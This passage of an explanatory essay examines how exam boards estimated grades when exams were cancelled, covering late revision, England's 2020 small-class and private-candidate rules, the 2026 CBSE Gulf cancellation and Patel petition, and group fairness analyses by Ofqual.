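Ben's earlier results might also help. If he gained 20 marks between his GCSE mocks and his GCSEs, his teacher has some reason to expect another surge, because luck alone would rarely produce a gain that large. A levels are harder to catch up on, but knowing a student's history like this gives teachers a real advantage over formulas.

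More recent exam results also help teachers forecast grades. At one English exam board, teachers forecast 48% of A-level grades correctly in 2012 and 43% in 2014. Cambridge Assessment (2015) suggested that accuracy may have fallen because reforms had removed most January exams, which teachers had used as a guide.

### What the last weeks are worth

Students do a lot of their studying late. *Influence of COVID-19 confinement in students performance in higher education* (2020) counted the online practice tests that students took for a university computing course. In 2017/18, students took 396 tests, about a third of the total, in the last six days before the final exam. They took 222 of those on the day before the exam or the day itself.

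It is less clear how much students gain from this. *Available study time and undergraduate student exam performance* compared two groups of economics students in Israel, one of which had four more days to prepare for a later exam. The extra days made no statistically significant difference to grades. The estimated effect for women was large but could have been due to chance.

*Unsuccessful in exams?* (Beiter, 2025) describes research on 1,596 students in four chemistry courses, where those who worked regularly got better grades. This doesn't show that their habits caused the difference, because regular workers may be more able or more motivated. But the cause hardly matters for forecasting. If students who leave things late tend to do worse, a board has some reason to think that Chloes outnumber Bens.

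FFT Education Datalab collected schools' final GCSE predictions in May and June, when teachers could allow for last-minute revision. Teachers predicted a grade 4 or better in 78% of cases, but students achieved one in only 74%, so teachers may have hoped for more late improvement around this borderline than there was. At the top they were too cautious, predicting a grade 9 in 4.3% of cases when students achieved one in 5.2%.

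The most useful evidence on late study comes from football tournaments. The men's World Cup and European Championship take place in the summers of even-numbered years and overlap with the later part of England's GCSE season, when lessons have stopped and students are supposed to be revising on their own. Students don't choose whether they turn 16 in an even or an odd year, so the tournaments work much like an experiment in which some year groups lose revision time and others don't.

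Metcalfe, Burgess and Proud (2019), in *Students' effort and educational achievement*, used this accident of timing to study about 3.5 million state school students who took GCSEs from 2002 to 2008. In tournament years, the odds of getting at least five grades at C or better were 12% lower. For a student with a 55% chance, this means a fall to about 52%. (The paper also describes the fall as 6 percentage points, which seems too large for that change in the odds.)

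The effect was much bigger for white boys poor enough to qualify for free school meals, whom the researchers assumed to be especially keen on football. Their odds of reaching the five-grade benchmark were 28% lower, which would reduce the share who reached it from 21% in other years to about 16%.

The researchers also compared each student's grades in subjects with exams during the tournament period with their grades in subjects examined earlier, and checked whether the gap changed in tournament years. This removes anything that affects all of a student's subjects equally, such as general ability. Grades fell by 0.017 of a standard deviation on average and by 0.065 for the boys in the keen group. With a standard deviation of 15 marks, as in the earlier examples, those falls are about a quarter of a mark and one mark. The comparison probably understates the loss, because it leaves out the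 effect of any revision that students missed in every subject. Coursework also counted towards these grades, and the researchers estimated that the effect on the exams alone was about 1.67 times as large.

These findings are less certain than a sample of 25 million grades suggests. The data cover only three tournament years, because the researchers counted 2008, when England failed to qualify, as an ordinary year. The margins of error become about 60 times wider if the analysis treats the data as a handful of years instead of millions of separate students. *Student effort and educational attainment*, an earlier version of the study by Metcalfe, Burgess and Proud, put the average effect at 0.12 of a standard deviation, about seven times the published figure. The IFS, a British economic research institute, has cited a loss of up to a third of a grade per subject for poorer boys, which is much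 larger than the published estimates imply.

Metcalfe and colleagues had no data on how long anyone studied, so part of the effect could come from students thinking about football during the exam. But they cite other evidence that study time matters. Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner found that American college students who happened to get a roommate with a games console studied less and got worse grades.

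A loss of one mark is still much smaller than the 15 marks Ben stood to gain. But the football figures are averages that include students who ignored the tournament, and a tournament takes up only some of the time for revision, whereas cancelling an exam removes the reason to revise at all.

### Boys, girls and the mock

A board could treat all students alike if late learners were spread evenly among them, but many people think they are mostly boys. *Do learning styles differ between genders?*, from the English exam board AQA, describes the stereotype that boys cram before exams while girls study evenly through the year. England's results give this stereotype modest support at best. Head teachers' leaders thought a move from coursework to final exams had probably narrowed girls' lead in GCSE grades of C or better, but the lead fell only from 8.8 percentage points in 2014 to 8.4 in 2015, according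 to The Independent's *Boys catching up with girls in GCSE exam performance, new results show*.

Comparing mocks with the real exam is a better test. *Gender Gap under Pressure* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2019) does this for the Gaokao, China's highly competitive university entrance exam. It finds that women did worse relative to men in the real exam than in the mocks. Grades based on the mocks would therefore have given women better results, compared with men, than the exam did.

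Pressure probably explains at least some of why men seem to learn more than women in the last weeks. Women's results also suffered more than men's after an earlier exam on the same day had gone badly, when there was too little time between exams for learning to explain the difference. Fernández-Kranz calls differences between the sexes under pressure a recurring finding, with boys often ahead in high-stakes maths exams even when the same girls do as well or better in tests that matter less. A gain between mock and exam can therefore reflect both new learning and an ability to perform under pressure. There may also be more late improvers among state school and poorer students, if *Grade expectations* is right that their paths are more volatile.

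### Whether crammed knowledge lasts

Ben's mocks are arguably a better guide to his competence than the exam would have been, because he may soon forget what he crams. Aisha has worked steadily, so she may remember more.

Psychologists have compared people who study in one block (massed) with people who study for the same amount of time with gaps between sessions (spaced). In the vocabulary experiment in *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains*, people with gaps of a few minutes did best at the end of the learning period. A day later, they were roughly level with people who had left 12 hours between sessions. The 12-hour group was clearly ahead after one week and after four weeks, which an exam on the day after the last session would not have shown.

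Spaced study has an advantage in classrooms too. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) combined 31 results covering more than 3,000 students and found that spaced study was better by 0.54 of a standard deviation. The advantage tended to be larger when the test came later, though no study waited more than 42 days. Results varied widely between studies.

Mathematics may be a partial exception. Ebersbach and Barzagar Nazari (2020), in *No Robust Effect of Distributed Practice on the Short- and Long-Term Retention*, taught 235 university students to count permutations, the possible orderings of a set of things. The students practised either straight away or after a gap of 1 or 11 days. The gap made no difference to their results one or five weeks later. But *Distributed Practice* describes earlier experiments with similar problems, in which students did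 better after one week and after four if they had spread their practice over two sessions a week apart.

An advantage of 0.54 is about 8 marks if the standard deviation is 15. Aisha and Ben would have been almost level in June, so on this rough estimate she would be about 8 marks ahead by August, which supports giving her some credit for steady work. But in their last mocks she was 14 marks ahead of Ben, and he was level with Chloe, even though he would have known far more than her in June.

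Even 8 marks is probably too many, because Ben's burst isn't what psychologists call massed study, which means going over the same material back to back. A student who revises for six weeks can return to each topic every week, and Mawson and Kang found the most consistent benefits with gaps of seven days.

Ben was also taught most of the material in lessons before he revised it. In *Spacing effects in learning* (2008), Cepeda, Vul and colleagues taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. For a test a year later, the best gap was about 5 to 10% of that delay, or roughly 18 to 37 days. A lesson in April followed by revision in May fits this rather well. The spacing only helps with material Ben took in during the lessons, because anything he missed then was new to him in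 May.

Students with excellent grades also forget a great deal. *New research shows freshers struggle to remember basic A-level concepts* (2014) reports a test of 594 bioscience students in their first week at five British universities, about three months after their A levels. Almost all had an A, but they answered only 40% of the 38 multiple-choice questions correctly. Harriet Jones, who led the research, blamed schools for cramming facts. But the reported results don't separate crammers from steady workers, and her claim that students had forgotten about 60% of what they had learned assumes they could have answered every question in June.

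Over longer periods, how much students remember also depends on what they do after the exam. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 former students of a psychology course and found that their memory of it declined for three years and then levelled off. AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* points out that studies showing rapid forgetting generally involve people who haven't gone back to the material, and that people remember more if they review it. A chemistry undergraduate, for example, will have to review a lot of A-level chemistry.

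A burst of study can also affect students after they have forgotten the facts. Metcalfe and colleagues cite research by Falch, Nyhus and Strøm in which even a few days of intense preparation for a high-stakes test affected whether students later enrolled in higher education.

The argument that students forget what they have learned also counts against ordinary exams, which reward what students know in June. A board that wanted to certify lasting competence could test students in October without warning. A January mock is a poor substitute because students can cram for that too.

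### Two complaints about the same grade

Ben could complain that his D misstates what he would have known on the day of the exam. He could also complain that he planned his year around an announced rule that only the final exam counted, and the authorities changed it when it was too late for him to improve his mock results.

How strong the first complaint is depends on when the exams were cancelled. The government cancelled England's 2020 exams in March, well before they were due to start, so Ben would have had no reason to begin his burst of study. If the certificate should state current competence, a mark in the low 50s is about right. His complaint is then about the choice of question, and he would do better under the one England asked its teachers that year.

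In 2026, the CBSE cancelled papers in the Gulf the day before students were due to sit them. A student like Ben had probably done most of his revision by then, so his pre-board mark understated what he knew that week. His case is much stronger, and a short test could have confirmed what he knew.

The second complaint, which students in the Gulf could also make about their pre-boards, doesn't depend on how much Ben would have learned. *Five big reasons your Year 12 mock exams DO matter*, an article on the student website The Student Room, says that grades in first-year A-level mocks "won't count towards your final A-level grades". It still urges students to revise, because most teachers use these mocks to predict grades for university applications. A student who ignored this advice took a known risk with university offers, but had no reason to think their final grades were at risk too.

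Chloe can make this complaint too, even though her 53 is what she would have got in the exam. She was just as entitled to leave her revision until May. Aisha relied on the same rule, but the change did her no harm. Some of the IB's top students in the UAE were in her position in 2026. Husain (2026), in *It's the fruit of two years of labour*, quotes one who got the maximum of 45 points and "wasn't too stressed" about the cancelled exams, having worked consistently all year. But Husain interviewed only high achievers, and students who had planned to catch up in April may have felt very differently.

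A more accurate estimate would resolve the first complaint but not the second. Ben was harmed by losing the chance to prepare for a test that counts, whether or not he also has a right to show that he has improved. But it would be wrong to compensate him with a 68 if he never learned the material, because universities and employers also rely on the certificate.

A board can fairly reply that it never promised to hold exams during a war. This reply is stronger than it was in 2020, since students can now find out that exams are sometimes cancelled and that earlier work may then count. But the board would be expecting students to revise all year for tests that officially don't count, on the small chance that exams are cancelled.

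## Students with few or no records

Students who learn late at least have a record, even if it is out of date. Others have hardly any record, or go to a school where so few people have taken the subject that its past results mean very little.

A student's own record can be thin for many reasons. Private candidates and home-educated students may have done years of work that nobody at their exam centre has seen. Adults who return to study may have last sat an exam in their teens. A student who arrived from abroad in January has marks from another school system, and one who was ill all winter may have missed every mock. A school's record is also thin if the school has just opened, it teaches the subject to only three or four students a year, or very few people in the country take the subject.

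Students with few records and schools with few records need different remedies. A teacher at a new school may have taught a student for two years and know exactly what they can do, but the board can't tell whether that teacher grades generously. At a large college, the board can predict the number of As in chemistry fairly well, but nobody knows whether a student who arrived in January should get one. Trusting teachers helps a lot at the new school but hardly at all at the college. A private candidate may lack both kinds of record.

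Some students had a longer record than the boards used. For A levels in 2020, *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* told boards to use GCSE results only for students who were 18 and had at least three GCSEs, and to leave out international GCSEs. The calculation therefore treated a 30-year-old with excellent GCSEs as having no prior attainment. This did less harm than it might seem, because GCSE results affected only how many good grades a class received, not which students got them.

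### What four past students can show

Suppose that, in the long run, a quarter of a school's chemistry students earn an A. The share in any one group of past students will differ from a quarter by luck. Statisticians call the typical size of this difference the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true share, 0.25, and n is the number of past students.

| Past students | Standard error | Chance that none of them got an A |
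|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 percentage points | 32% |
| 10 | 14 points | 6% |
| 25 | 9 points | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 4 points | effectively zero |
| 200 | 3 points | effectively zero |

If the school has had four past students, there is a 32% chance that none of them got an A, and a board that relied on its record would then expect none this year. There is a 26% chance that at least two of them got one, which would make the school look at least twice as good as it is.

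The same logic applies to a student's own marks, but for a student with no record, the first mark makes by far the biggest difference. In the earlier example of Leila's test, true scores in her group had a variance of 180 and luck added 45. If a board has no mark for a student and uses the group average, it will typically be wrong by 13.4 marks. One test reduces this error to 6 marks, two tests to 4.5 and four tests to 3.3, as long as the student's competence doesn't change in the meantime.

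### Three ways to fill the gap

When a school has few past students, a board can rely partly on the average of a larger group. Kelley's formula gives the weight for each. Suppose that schools' true shares of As typically differ from a national share of 25% by 10 percentage points, which is a variance of 100. With four past students, luck adds a variance of about 469, so the school's record should get a weight of 100 / 569, or 18%. If two of the four students got an A, the best estimate for this year is about 29%, not 50%. With 200 past students, the weight on the school's record would be 91%.

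This is statistically sound, but it means treating an excellent new school as nearly average until it has built up a record, so its first students get lower grades than they deserve. For private candidates, it is unclear which group to use. They include teenagers taught at home, adults who need a qualification for work and people retaking an exam they failed, so their overall average is a poor guide to any of them.

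Trusting the teacher avoids this and uses the judgement of the one person who may know the student well. But nobody can check the grade. A generous teacher's students have an advantage over a strict teacher's, and a teacher who only met the student in January may be guessing.

The remaining option is to issue no grade. This avoids misleading employers and universities, but all the harm falls on the student, who may lose a year. Between them, England and India used all three options.

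### England's rule for small classes

England's boards graded larger classes with the statistical model, which relied on the school's past results. For smaller classes they brought in the grades that teachers had submitted. How much these counted depended on the harmonic mean of two numbers:

H = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here a is the number of students taking the subject at the school in 2020, and b is the number in the past years that the boards used, usually three for A levels. The rule had three parts:

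- If H was below 5, or the school had no past students in the subject, every student kept the centre assessment grade.
- If H was between 5 and 15, the boards blended the two sets of results. The share of each grade in the teachers' assessments had a weight of (15 − H) / 10, and the model's share had the rest.
- If H was above 15, the boards used the model alone.

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A new college with 30 chemists in 2020 and only two before that has an H of 3.75, so all 30 would have kept their teachers' grades. H was a sensible choice of measure because a given H implies the same amount of random variation, however the students are divided between past and present. If every student has the same chance p of an A, the gap between the past share of As and this year's share has a variance of p(1 − p)(1/a + 1/b), which equals 2p(1 − p) / H.

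For a school whose class had been the same size for four years, the rule worked out as follows:

| Students in 2020 | Past students | H | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 90% |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 60% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 0% |

Suppose the teachers of the class of eight put down four As and the model produced two. The blended share is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 25% = 32.5%, or 2.6 students. The boards would have rounded this to three, so the top three students in the teachers' ranking would have got an A.

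Subjects with fewer than 100 students in the whole country kept their teachers' grades whatever the size of the class.

The upper threshold looks rather low. With 10 students this year and 30 in the past, the teachers' grades had no weight. But if each student had a 25% chance of an A, luck alone would typically make this year's share of As differ from the past share by 16 percentage points, or one or two students out of the ten. A reader commenting on an article by FFT Education Datalab (2020) pointed out that Ofqual had another formula, which would have given teachers' grades some weight in larger classes too. Ofqual had decided against it to give priority to the statistics.

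The rule was statistically reasonable, but teachers' grades were so generous that students in a class of three, who kept them, had a large advantage over students in a class of 30. Amara, the outstanding chemist in a class of 25, couldn't get an A* from the model unless a classmate also had excellent GCSEs. In a class of three, she would have kept the A* her teacher gave her.

Private schools often teach A levels in small classes and can afford to offer subjects that few students choose, such as Latin. A sixth-form college may enter 200 students for psychology. Private schools were therefore well placed to gain from the rule, although it applied to every type of school and would have helped a state school with four further maths students just as much. FFT Education Datalab said, in reply to a reader of its article, that results had risen more in subjects with few students, such as music.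 This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which schools those students went to.

Using the model for every class would have worked poorly, because its results for a class of three would have been mostly luck. Ofqual could have lowered small classes' grades by the amount teachers across the country were too generous on average, but this would have hurt students whose teachers had been strict. Small classes' advantage lasted only four days, until the reversal on 17 August.

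### Private candidates in England

The boards left private candidates out when they calculated how many of each grade a school should get. They made an exception for students of certain distance-learning providers, whom they treated like a school's own students. Once everyone else had a grade, the boards fitted each private candidate into the school's ranking.

A private candidate ranked between two students with Bs got a B, even if the school had proposed an A. One ranked between a student with an A and a student with a B got the grade the school proposed, but never anything above an A or below a B. A candidate at the top of the ranking could not get a lower grade than the student just below, but their grade had no upper limit.

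This meant, oddly, that if Amara's school had ranked a private candidate just above her and submitted an A* for both, the private candidate would have got the A* and Amara an A. The private candidate would not have been competing for the school's fixed number of grades, so no other student would have had to lose one.

However, the boards could do this only if the school had graded and ranked the candidate. Many centres give private candidates little more than a desk and an invigilator, and a centre that had never seen a candidate's work had no honest basis for a grade. Private candidates whom no centre would grade got no grade in August and had to wait for the extra exams that autumn, which were too late for most university courses starting that year.

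### The Patel petition

India's CBSE faced the same difficulty in 2026, when it cancelled exams across the Gulf. Its scheme of 27 March used marks from school tests, but private candidates had no school to supply them. They had earlier board results, because all four categories of private candidate in CBSE (2025), the notice for the 2026 exams, had taken Class 12 before. Some had failed a subject, while others had passed and were taking an "improvement" exam to get a better mark.

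The March scheme did not estimate missing marks for students retaking a subject they had failed, known in India as compartment candidates. Careers360 reported that these students could sit a supplementary exam in July instead. This was probably wise, since an estimate based on their earlier result might well have failed them again.

Pransu Jigarkumar Patel, a private candidate from Al Jubail in Saudi Arabia, entered exams in physics, chemistry, mathematics, English and computer science to improve his marks, according to Bar and Bench's *Overseas student moves Supreme Court after CBSE withholds Class 12 improvement result* (2026). He sat physics and chemistry before the board, CBSE, cancelled the other three exams. CBSE then withheld his result.

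Patel took the case to India's Supreme Court. *Centre to SC* (Shukla, 2026) reported his arguments that the delay threatened his chances of a place on an engineering degree and that leaving out private candidates was arbitrary and discriminatory. He asked for a result under the special scheme or, failing that, a special exam in the cancelled subjects.

At a hearing on 8 June, the board's lawyer replied that schools had to assess their own students and that private candidates had no school record (New Kerala, 2026). That was true, but the board had known since March that its scheme depended on school records. The judges said that a student could miss out on admission because of a late result (The Pioneer's *Supreme Court issues Notice to CBSE on plea*). On 12 June the government said it was drafting a policy and asked for time until 22 June (Free Press Journal's *Policy Being Formulated To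 Declare Results Of Class 12 Private Students*).

The board issued the policy on 21 June, and the government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, presented it to the court the next day. For each cancelled subject:

missing mark = 0.4 × Class 10 theory mark + 0.6 × Class 12 theory mark

The theory mark is the mark for the written exam. Some private candidates had taken Class 12 more than once, and News On AIR's *CBSE frames new policy for students affected by Gulf exam cancellations* (2026) reported that Mehta told the judges the "last attempted" exam would count. A student who did worse the second time would therefore get the lower mark. It is less clear which Class 10 mark should be used for a subject such as biology, which students take at that stage as part of general science.

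Mehta told the court that the board had emailed Patel his result and his marks were higher than before. Patel's lawyer then asked the judges to protect his right to see his answer scripts and have them re-marked, but they said he had not asked for this in his petition. They closed the case and left him free to pursue any remaining complaint elsewhere, according to Prokerala's *SC closes plea on withheld CBSE result after Centre issues fresh policy* (2026). Mittal (2026), in *CBSE Class XII Boards*, also reported that the case was over, but Mohanty wrote that the judges had set another hearing in two weeks.

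### Why retakers are the hardest case

Take a student who got 80 in Class 10 and 60 in Class 12, and entered again to improve. The formula gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68, whatever the student has learned since. Here are three such students, with marks out of 100:

| Class 10 | Last Class 12 exam | What they would get now | Mark under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| 80 | 60 | 85 | 68 |
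| 60 | 80 | 90 | 72 |

The policy always changes a student's last Class 12 mark by 0.4 × (Class 10 mark − Class 12 mark), so it raises the marks of students who did better at 16 than at 18 and lowers the marks of those who did worse at 16. The students in the top and middle rows both gain 8 marks, although the first has learned nothing and the second has learned a great deal. The student in the bottom row loses 8 marks because they improved between 16 and 18, even though they have improved again since.

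Patel's higher marks are therefore weak evidence that the policy was fair to him. The increase might have come from his new physics and chemistry papers or from good results in Class 10. Any increase in the three cancelled subjects can't have come from what he had learned since his last attempt.

One argument for using the Class 10 mark is that people often retake an exam after an unusually bad day, and an older mark may pull the estimate back towards their normal standard. But the Class 10 mark comes from an easier course and is at least two years older.

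No choice of weights would solve the problem with retakers' records. Most students' records are at least meant to show how they are doing, but retakers enter the exam because they think theirs no longer do. Giving all retakers their old marks would make entering pointless. Adding the average gain of past retakers to those marks would fail as it did for Ben and Chloe, because old marks don't show who has studied since. A teacher might know who has, but a private candidate may not have a teacher.

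The board did have some newer evidence about Patel, because he had sat two papers that spring. If a student in his position had gone from 55 to 75 in physics and from 60 to 78 in chemistry, that would be a good reason to expect some improvement in mathematics, and perhaps a little in English. Cambridge relied on a similar idea in Mauritius, but it used papers in the same subject, which are a much better guide. Using results from other subjects would not have helped a private candidate who had entered only for mathematics.

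### A rough grade on time

The government's best defence was Mehta's point that the policy let students apply for higher studies without delay. This matters more to many students than a few marks. If a degree course requires 65, the student with a rough grade of 68 can start that summer instead of a year later.

Waiting for a real exam would have taken much longer. The June policy let dissatisfied students take the next regular exam, and the board later added the special exams in October. Saseendran reported that these were open to private candidates who had received estimated marks. The results came out on 6 November, according to Jagran Josh's *CBSE Class 12 Special Examination Result 2026 Released for West Asia* (2026), nearly eight months after the cancellation.

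But getting a rough grade on time helps some retakers much more than others. If the course requires 75, the student who would now get 85 is rejected with a 68, just as they would have been with no mark. They could correct the mark by taking the October exam, but they would still have missed the year. The student who had learned nothing since the last attempt could keep the extra 8 marks by not taking the October exam.

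## Whether the errors fall evenly across groups

No national dataset records who revises late, so a regulator can't check directly whether students like Ben lose out. It can only compare groups that are in the data, such as boys and girls, or students who do and don't qualify for free school meals. Even then, people can mean quite different things when they ask whether errors fall evenly.

### Three standards

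Let Y be the grade that a student's competence deserves and X the grade on the certificate, in points from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*. Let g be a group, and read the vertical bar as "among". Three plausible standards are:

- No group's grades are too high or too low on average: mean(X − Y | g) = 0 for every g.
- Wrong grades are equally common in every group: P(X ≠ Y | g) is the same for every g.
- Equally able students have equal chances, whatever their group: for any given Y, P(X | Y, g) is the same for every g.

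Researchers who study algorithms call standards of this kind group fairness. Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beyond "Fairness"* that individual fairness instead concerns whether similar people can expect similar decisions.

To see how the first two standards come apart, suppose that a board forecasts a B for 100 steady students and 100 volatile ones, and puts the forecasts on their certificates. In the exam they would have earned:

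| Group | C | B | A | Average error | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steady students | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 volatile students | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

The average error is zero in both groups, but the volatile students get two and a half times as many wrong grades. Their errors cancel out across the group because 25 of them get one grade too high. This doesn't help the 25 who deserved an A and got a lower grade, and they never agreed to lose out so that others could gain.

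The third standard fails too, once we include students with different forecasts. Suppose the board forecasts a B for another 100 students in each group, and they vary around their forecast in the same way as the first 100. Among the steady students, 90 would have earned an A (80 with a forecast of A and 10 with a forecast of B), and 80 of them get one, or 89%. Among the volatile students, 75 would have earned an A and only 50 get one, or 67%.

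A board can't always fix this by adjusting the forecasts. The two schools in the earlier example, whose forecasts were equally accurate but averaged 60 and 70, meet the first two standards. They fail the third, because top students at the first school had forecasts about 4 marks lower than top students at the second. Adding 4 marks to every forecast at the first school would correct that, but would make its grades 4 marks too high on average.

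Madaio and colleagues cite a proof by Chouldechova that several common measures of fairness can't all hold at once when groups differ in their underlying rates of success. Someone has to choose which measures to meet, and more data won't settle that choice.

### What Ofqual compared in 2020

All three standards depend on Y, which nobody knew in 2020 because there were no exams. Ofqual's researchers therefore looked at whether the gaps between groups had changed. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini compared about 470,000 A-level entries from 2020 with similar numbers from 2018 and 2019, in the same 30 subjects and at the same 2,547 schools and colleges. They repeated the comparison for the teachers' grades, the model's grades and the final grades, which were the higher of the two.

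These are some of the gaps they found, in percentage points:

| Gap | A or better, 2019 | Model, 2020 | Final, 2020 | C or better, 2019 | Model, 2020 | Final, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls over boys | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| White over Black students | 8.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Students without special educational needs over those with them | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
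| Students not eligible for free school meals over those eligible | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Students from the least deprived third of areas over the most deprived | 7.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

Some change in these gaps from year to year is normal. The gap between White and Black students at C or better grew by 1.2 points between 2018 and 2019, when both year groups sat exams. The special needs gap at A or better was 1.2 points in 2018, so using 2019 as the baseline makes the later increase look a little larger than it was.

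The final grades seem to have hurt poorer students at the top and helped them in the middle, but raising every student's grade by the same amount would produce much of this pattern. In 2019, students not eligible for free meals averaged 3.50 points and eligible students averaged 3.24. Suppose each group's results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.38, and teachers give every student half a grade more. The gap at A or better would widen from 5.4 to 6.8 percentage points, because more of the better-off students were just below the boundary. The gap at C or better would narrow from 6.2 to 4.6 percentage points, because most of the better-off students had already passed that boundary.

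The real gap in average grades between these two groups was 0.27 of a grade in both 2019 and 2020. A newspaper could therefore have truthfully reported that the free meals gap had widened, narrowed or stayed the same, depending on the measure it used. A poorer student who needs an A for a selective university has good reason to care most about the measure on which the gap widened, even if the teachers favoured nobody.

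Lee and colleagues also compared students with similar GCSE results and backgrounds, and found no meaningful change by ethnicity or deprivation. They concluded that there was no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged groups. Their method covers only what happened between GCSEs and A levels. As they point out, if poverty had already lowered a student's GCSE results, this comparison would hide that part of its effect.

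What can a comparison with earlier years establish? The gap on the certificates is:

awarded gap = deserved gap + difference in average error

If the deserved gap hasn't changed, any change in the awarded gap comes from the grading. With this much data, a large new bias against a recorded group would almost certainly have shown up, unless a real improvement in that group's performance cancelled it out. If poorer students would have narrowed their gap to 0.20 of a grade in the exams, but the awarded gap stayed at 0.27, they would have lost 0.07 of a grade relative to everyone else and the comparison would show no change.

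Ofqual's comparison also tests only a weak version of the first standard. Everyone's grades can be half a grade too high without changing the gaps between groups' averages. The steady and volatile students would also pass this test, because both groups average a B with or without an exam. If poorer high achievers are more volatile, as *Grade expectations* suggests, they could get far more wrong grades than other students without changing any of the averages that Ofqual compared.

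### What changed under teachers' grades

In Ofqual's later evaluation, Stratton and colleagues found that centre assessment grades were about half a grade higher than earlier results at A level, and 0.4 of a grade higher at GCSE. Most relationships between grades and students' characteristics had hardly changed. Students' earlier exam results were by far the best predictor of their grades, and explained 38% of the variation at A level, up from 32% in 2019.

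The largest change by sex was among students with similar GCSEs and backgrounds. In 2018 and 2019, boys did better at A level than similar girls by 0.22 to 0.24 of a grade, even though girls had better results overall. In 2020 the boys' lead fell to 0.06. Lee and colleagues thought this was probably a real change in attainment, because they found nothing similar at GCSE. This is possible, but the lead would have had to shrink by about three-quarters in one year, after barely changing the year before.

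Teachers gave Ofqual another possible explanation. They said boys' work often improves towards the end of the year, and that they couldn't honestly give credit for a "last-minute push" that hadn't happened. If so, boys who would have improved late lost out, although girls who do worse under exam pressure may have got fairer grades than usual.

Private schools' A-level grades rose by 0.55 of a grade, compared with 0.51 at ordinary state schools and 0.39 at sixth-form colleges. This is a bit surprising, because private schools already had the highest grades and so the least room to improve. After allowing for students' backgrounds and the school's past results, private school students' odds of an A or better rose from 1.29 to 1.98 times those at ordinary state schools. If a student had an even chance at an ordinary state school, the chance at a private school would have risen from 56% to 66%.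 Small classes also got more generous grades, but they don't fully explain the gap, since the analysis allowed for class size.

Schools in the most deprived areas also gained, by about 0.1 of a grade relative to schools in average areas. Stratton and colleagues suggest that these schools had more room to rise because they started lower.

However, students' recorded characteristics explain very little of the variation in their grades. In 2020, about 57% of the variation in A-level grades was between students, or between one student's subjects, for reasons Ofqual couldn't identify. In an exam year, most of this variation presumably comes from work, talent and luck on the day. In 2020 it could also have come from teachers' mistakes, and Stratton and colleagues say they can't tell whether it followed the usual pattern. So most of the possible error is in variation that comparing groups doesn't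 measure.

Missing data is a smaller problem. More than 40% of A-level entries from private schools and sixth-form colleges had no record of ethnicity or free school meals. The share was similar each year, so it shouldn't distort the changes from year to year much.

### Who the model marked down

Another way to look for unfairness is to ask whose grades the model cut. In *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, another Ofqual study, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues found that 10.3% of A-level students had lost at least three grades in total, such as one grade in each of three subjects. After allowing for school and subjects, they predicted a 15.7% chance of this for a White girl at a typical school and 14.5% for a White boy, compared with 17% for an Asian girl and 15.6% for an Asian boy. They found no evidence of a link with deprivation, special needs or the language students spoke at home.

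These differences are small, but adjusting for the school may hide some of the unfairness people were worried about. The model set the number of good grades separately for each school and subject, so an unfair cut would typically affect a whole class. If schools with many poor students had faced larger cuts, a comparison that adjusted for differences between schools could miss much of that disparity. Noden and colleagues did not set out to explain why some schools lost more than others.

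*Pupils with graduate parents received an unfair advantage in their A-level results* (Anders, Macmillan and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 300 A-level students by University College London and the LSE. Those with graduate parents were 17 percentage points more likely to report that their teachers' grades were higher than the model's, which suggests that the reversal helped some families more than others. With so few students, the true difference could easily be 10 points smaller or larger. The advantage was unfair only if the teachers' grades were too high, and some of those with graduate parents may simply have been good students at schools with weak past results.

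### The teacher-assessed grades of 2021

In 2021 no model limited the grades schools gave, and the gaps between types of school grew. *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis* (Lee, 2021) compared students with similar GCSE results. At grade A or above, private schools' lead over academies, the most common type of state school, grew from 10 percentage points in 2019 to 15 in 2021. Sixth-form colleges fell from 1 point behind academies to 6 behind.

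(Lee put the private schools' lead at 10 points in 2020 too, which sits awkwardly with the large rise in odds that Stratton and colleagues found. The two analyses allowed for different things, so the size of private schools' advantage that year is uncertain.)

The gaps at A or better also widened by about 1.4 points each for Black students, students eligible for free meals and those from the most deprived areas. Boys went from 3 points ahead of girls with similar GCSEs to 2 points behind. At GCSE, students eligible for free meals and Gypsy and Roma students lost ground, by no more than 0.18 of a grade. Most other gaps hardly changed, and the widening was small compared with the overall rise in grades. The chance of an A or better for Lee's "average" A-level entry rose from 13% in 2019 to 39% in 2021.

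These students had also missed much more school than those of 2020, so the teachers may not be to blame. Lee considered the effects of the pandemic and of the grading method "impossible to disentangle". Private schools may have taught better online, in which case part of their larger lead was real. Teachers assessed only what they had taught, which protected students whose schools had fallen behind. The Sutton Trust, an education charity, objected that teachers couldn't allow for an individual student's lost learning, even if that student had no computer or quiet place to work.

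There is some evidence that generosity or pressure played a part. In *Attainment and Assessment*, Anders, Cullinane and colleagues (2023) report that 43% of private school students said their grades were higher than they had expected, compared with 29% at comprehensives. In *Teachers at affluent schools more likely to face parent grade pressure*, Booth reports that parents had approached or pressured 23% of private school teachers about grades, compared with 17% at the more affluent state schools. These figures do not show how many grades changed as a result.

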